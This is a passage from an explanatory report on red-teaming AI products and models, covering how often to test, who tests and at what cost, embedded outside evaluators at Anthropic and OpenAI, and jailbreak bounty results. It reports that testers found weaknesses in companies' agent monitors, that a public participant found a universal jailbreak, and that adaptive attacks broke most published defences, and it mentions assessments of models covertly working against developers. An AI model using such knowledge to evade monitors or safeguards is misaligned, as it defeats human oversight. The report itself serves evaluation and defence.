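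Using different people probably helps too. In the longer term, Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding attacks than all the participants in its reward schemes combined. This suggests outsiders were still finding attacks that its staff had missed. A team can miss attacks because, as CSET explains, the organisers choose testers and scenarios according to the harms they expect. A second round with the same instructions is therefore likely to overlook the same things.

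A company can estimate how many weaknesses its red-teaming rounds miss by giving the same version of a model to two teams that don't share notes. Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, with six in common. The first team found six of the second team's 10, so its chance of finding a given weakness (d in the interval formula) is roughly 60%. If 12 is about 60% of the total, there are about 20 weaknesses. Together the teams found 16 different ones, so about four remain.

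Biologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. In red-teaming, it fails if the teams think alike. Two teams of security specialists may both concentrate on ways to steal money and ignore the problems confused customers might run into. Their lists will then overlap heavily, and the estimate will make the system look safer than it is.

Companies could also measure whether attacks are getting harder. CSET suggests measuring the edit distance between the prompts needed to defeat successive versions of a model, which is roughly the number of character or word changes needed to turn one prompt into another. If a tester can defeat the new version by changing two words of last quarter's attack, the developer has probably blocked the wording without fixing the weakness.

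### A year's schedule for the refund assistant

The shop has much less at stake than an AI company. Suppose a full round costs it £4,000, about three serious weaknesses arise each year, each costs £50 a day in improper refunds and lost customers, and a round has a 50% chance of finding each one. The formula gives an interval of 80 days, so the shop plans four full rounds a year. The events below, other than the regular rounds and the nightly test, are examples of what might happen.

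| When | What happens | What the shop tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Nothing in particular | The 402 test messages and every attack that has ever worked, on the staging copy |
| March | The assistant goes live | Full round on the finished system, with its real prompt, safeguards and refund limit |
| May | The AI company replaces the model | All old attacks before the switch, then two days of new ones aimed at the refund rules |
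| June | Regular round | Full round by new testers, who don't see the March results until the second day |
| August | Engineers add a function for cancelling orders | A short round on that function, including attempts to cancel a stranger's order |
| September | Regular round | Full round in which testers mostly play ordinary customers, including confused and angry ones |
| November | Regular round, brought forward from December | Full round on gift cards, late deliveries and large numbers of simultaneous refunds |
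| January | A trick with forged receipts spreads online | The trick and several variations on the same day; any that work join the nightly test |
| February | Yearly review | No new attacks; staff compare the rounds and set the next year's dates |

The November round comes early because a weakness does more harm when thousands of people are returning Christmas presents. The shop should finish its repairs before the rush and then avoid optional changes until late January. It would still install urgent fixes, after running the nightly test on each.

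New testers in June are less likely to miss the same weaknesses as the March team. If the shop hides the earlier results from them for a day, it can roughly measure how much the two teams' findings overlap, although it should leave out of the comparison any weaknesses it has fixed or introduced since March. In the September round, the shop looks for faults that a tester trying to steal money would miss.

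Small edits to the system prompt don't get their own round of red-teaming. They have to pass the nightly test before they reach customers, and the next full round covers them all together. The shop accepts some risk, since two edits that are harmless alone may cause trouble together. If it made many more edits than usual in July, it could reasonably bring the September round forward.

At the February review, the staff should count how many weaknesses the planned rounds found and how many the staff first heard about from customers or the fraud team. If the rounds found eight of nine, the schedule is probably adequate. If they found only one and customers reported the rest, repeating the same round every month would waste money. The shop should start by having its testers reproduce the eight failures that customers reported, to find out why nobody had tried them.

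## Who does the testing after release, and what does it cost?

Companies test their released models mainly with their own staff and software, and they publish very little about what this costs. Better figures exist for outside testers, who usually work in small teams. METR describes two exercises from 2026, the first at Anthropic and the second at OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Both exposed new weaknesses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a much larger effort, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years.

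### Staff, experts and the public

An in-house team can test versions that nobody outside has seen, and can trace a failure to the code that caused it. But its members work for the company that wants to release the product, and they can't attack everything, so they have to choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team starts with what a system can do and where people will use it, works out what harm could follow, and only then looks for attacks that would cause it. An invented fact, for example, matters far more when a model summarises patients' records than when the same model helps someone write stories. The refund shop's testers would start with the risk of money leaving its account. If they started with a list of well-known attacks, they might spend two days on a less harmful failure, such as getting the assistant to swear.

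Microsoft published that account in January 2025, when the team had run more than 80 exercises on over 100 products. Few of those products were agents that work alone for hours. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a newer approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a company's safety claims. This gives outsiders something definite to test, but the company chooses its claims, so a harm it has never mentioned may go untested. Microsoft's approach avoids that problem but depends more on the team's imagination.

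Companies hire contractors and specialists when their own staff can't judge an answer. A chemist, unlike most red teamers, can tell whether instructions for making a poison would work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments of GPT-5 on subjects including hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. Companies rarely publish outside testers' hours or pay. Specialists who hope for more work have a reason to avoid antagonizing the company.

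Government institutes such as AISI don't need the company's money and can work on subjects that involve secret information, but they need the company's cooperation to test unreleased models or switch off safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous. They point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

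Reward schemes bring in far more people. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past new safeguards on Claude and make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and that the company paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent, though most participants earned nothing. One participant found a single method that worked on all eight questions. In an earlier private round, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one, although the version they attacked also refused many harmless questions. Failing to find such a method in thousands of hours is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

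Automated attacks are cheap to run. At the prices Jain and Sandhu paid for simulated customers, 10,000 conversations would cost between $60 and $1,800. An attacker that plans ahead and makes many attempts would cost more.

| Who tests | Main strength | Access needed | What may distort the work | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Can find the cause of a failure | Code, unreleased versions, user reports | The employer wants to ship | Microsoft gives numbers of exercises and products, but no budget |
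| Contractors and specialists | Can judge answers in their own field | A working version, perhaps without safeguards | They may want to be hired again | Very few |
| Government institute | Secret or dangerous subjects | Early versions, by agreement | It needs the company to keep cooperating | AISI gives numbers of runs, but not the cost of each test |
| Independent evaluator | Can check the company's claims | Internal records and staff | The company can end the arrangement | From one person for three weeks to six for four months |
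| Members of the public | Variety | The released product | They look for whatever pays | 339 people, 3,700 hours and $55,000 in Anthropic's 2025 test |
| Automated attacker | Volume and exact repetition | Permission to send many messages | It inherits its builders' blind spots | 0.6 to 18 cents for a simulated customer's conversation |

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before then. Such testing also leaves out the company's monitors and procedures, which may matter as much as the model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can see records and talk to staff.

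In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, and because it considers such details risky to leak and seldom relevant to safety. Otherwise it encourages staff to talk to the six METR evaluators as they would to colleagues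 working on the same risks. The six can't share what they learn with the rest of METR.

Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. At the first, an evaluator gets only what a narrow study requires and needs the company's approval to publish. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories. The evaluator can then say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. METR has the third level, which combines these publication rights with the widest access. Anthropic still decides which information falls into the agreed categories, so an outsider who suspects the company of removing too much can rely only on what METR says.

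Two recent METR reports show what access can add, though neither is a clean test of these terms. METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report began under older terms, which let Anthropic block the review or remove any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. 春夏冬 reports that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. After reading examples of worrying behaviour, and of how the monitors had responded, in the unpublished version of the Risk Report, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It recommended that Anthropic red-team the monitoring system from end to end. Someone who could test only the released model would have had no basis for that recommendation.

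The second report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors develop AI faster.

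METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but readers couldn't check those conclusions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR relied on documents and conversations with staff, and that it didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself and had no chance to. He also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied, acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but arguing that the details were commercially sensitive. Both points can be true, so it matters that METR was free to tell readers about the redactions.

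Outside reviews of documents also take the company's time. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, received 110 pages of extra material when it reviewed one section of an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic answered more than 70 of SecureBio's questions over two months.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that evaluators would get employee-like access there too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a more limited task at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic.

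| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The level of risk, incidents and how safeguards work | Most internal tools and staff | No veto; redactions within agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and records, plus approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
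| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitors | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
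| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication and redact confidential information. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), don't allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor one weekend. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the logs, Apollo can tell the public only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

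Transluce accepted a more serious restriction in its six-week pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot includes at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but Transluce can't publish results about such models. If that model turned out to be much more deceptive than the released ones, the public wouldn't learn this from Transluce's report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone outside management will see them. Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

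Critics quickly objected that this wasn't what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The critics are right about that, but the pilots still give outsiders material they couldn't have seen before.

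These arrangements also cover little of what happens to customers. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, where its most alarming incident began. That is a sensible priority, but none of the four is meant to find out how ChatGPT responds to a distressed person six months after a release.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR is funded by donations, and AI companies let it use their models for free. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had estimated that each of METR's main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

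None of this gives the price of a single assessment. If a researcher costs an employer $400,000 a year, which is a guess, METR's eleven-week study cost about $210,000 in staff time, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI will cost about $800,000. Neither figure includes computing or the time the company's own staff spend answering questions.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly, which is a more conventional arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer evaluators to be paid from a pooled fund or by governments. Neither source exists yet, so a company that wants more evaluation than donors will fund has to pay its evaluators itself. Anthropic has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December.

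Refusing payment doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Gyges (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat no. He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He also thinks METR has too few people, and stresses that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

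Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Gyges's case against the comparison is stronger. A bank can't send its examiner away, as Anthropic can its evaluators. METR also can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it isn't a regulator in any useful sense. But it has published conclusions that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to soften, and has told readers when evidence was missing, which makes it a better source of information than a company's own announcement.

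### People or programs?

Studies disagree about whether people or programs are better at breaking models, partly because the studies use different tasks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security puzzles involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of the participants used automation, and they may well have been the most skilled, which would explain part of the gap. Successful manual attacks were often about five times faster, especially on puzzles that called for a creative idea.

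People did better than automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Automated methods adapted to each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In a separate competition with a $20,000 prize fund, more than 500 people defeated every defence they faced. This shows that a defence can survive automated attacks and still fail against a large group of determined people. It doesn't show that an average tester is better than an average program, because 500 people represent much more effort than one program.

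Anthropic's tests of Haiku 5.5 point to the same weakness, since the model resisted nearly all of Gray Swan's old automated attacks but did worse against a different set. METR's three-week exercises suggest that newcomers can find problems that existing staff and software miss. One or two newcomers found several weaknesses in the companies' monitors, which staff and software were already looking after.

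The shop's nightly test already repeats the old attacks, so the shop should save its paid testers' time for new ones. The £4,000 it budgeted for a full round might cover two outside testers for four days at £450 a day each, with £400 left for computing. If the testers spend two of those days retyping old attacks, the shop wastes half of their £3,600 fee.

### Finding faults faster than anyone can fix them

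Experience in software security suggests that when flaws become easier to find, repairs may not keep up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In November 2026, a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and others had probably received their reports only recently. Still, someone has to read and confirm each report, write a repair and check that nothing else breaks, and many maintainers are volunteers.

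Repairing a language model can be harder, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. If the refund assistant accepts anyone's claim to be from head office, the shop can add a rule to the prompt, but that may also make it reject a real manager. The AI company can instead retrain the model, which takes longer and may change its behaviour elsewhere. The shop has to test the assistant again after either change.

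Suppose an automated attacker produces 40 suspicious conversations a night. At 15 minutes each, an employee needs ten hours to read them, which is more than a working day. If the shop finds 12 real faults a week and its engineers can fix five, the backlog grows by seven a week and reaches 364 after a year. If the shop doubles the number of attacks and finds 24 faults a week, the backlog grows by 19 a week, and customers are no safer because the engineers still fix only five.

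The shop would do better to group the reports by cause and fix the most harmful causes first. Many of the 12 faults may be different ways to get a large refund from the assistant, and a firm refund limit in the payment function would make nearly all of those harmless. After that, the shop could reasonably spend some of its testing budget on another engineer.

### Red teaming as reassurance

In a paper subtitled *Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer and colleagues conclude that the term "red teaming" is so vague that when companies and policymakers offer it as an answer to every risk, it comes close to security theatre. A company can truthfully say that experts red-teamed its product even if it fixed none of the problems they found, and this may reassure customers more than it should.

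Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft write that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and that repeated rounds of attack and repair should make attacks more expensive. They don't claim that red teaming makes a product safe. That is a fair defence of the practice, but it doesn't justify a vague announcement. In October, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made the related criticism that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare.

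Publishing the test conditions along with the results is a better answer. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers, such as who took part and what they could use. Transluce plans to describe its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers could then see, for example, that testers found no problems in six weeks of work with a handful of models.

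Disclosure still won't show whether anyone acted on the findings. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on a company's decisions, and the GPT-4o launch shows that a company can listen to its testers and still go ahead. The best evidence that red teaming is more than reassurance would be a record of the launches it delayed and the faults it led companies to fix. Companies sometimes describe individual cases, but a complete record would also have to include the warnings they ignored.

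### What the work does to red teamers

Red teamers have to ask for harmful replies to find them. In one day, a tester may pretend to be suicidal, pose as someone who wants to abuse a child, and read whatever the model produces in response. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, treats the effect on testers' mental health as a workplace safety problem. It compares red teamers with content moderators, who also see disturbing material, and with actors, who also have to play people they would hate to be. These comparisons make it plausible that the work harms red teamers, but they can't show how many are harmed or how badly.

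Bullwinkel and colleagues also recognise the problem. They recommend letting testers stop when they need to and giving them mental health support. This is easier to arrange for employees than for contractors or members of the public, who may lose income if they stop. Automation can spare people from writing the worst messages, but someone still has to read the replies the software flags, and faster software will flag more.
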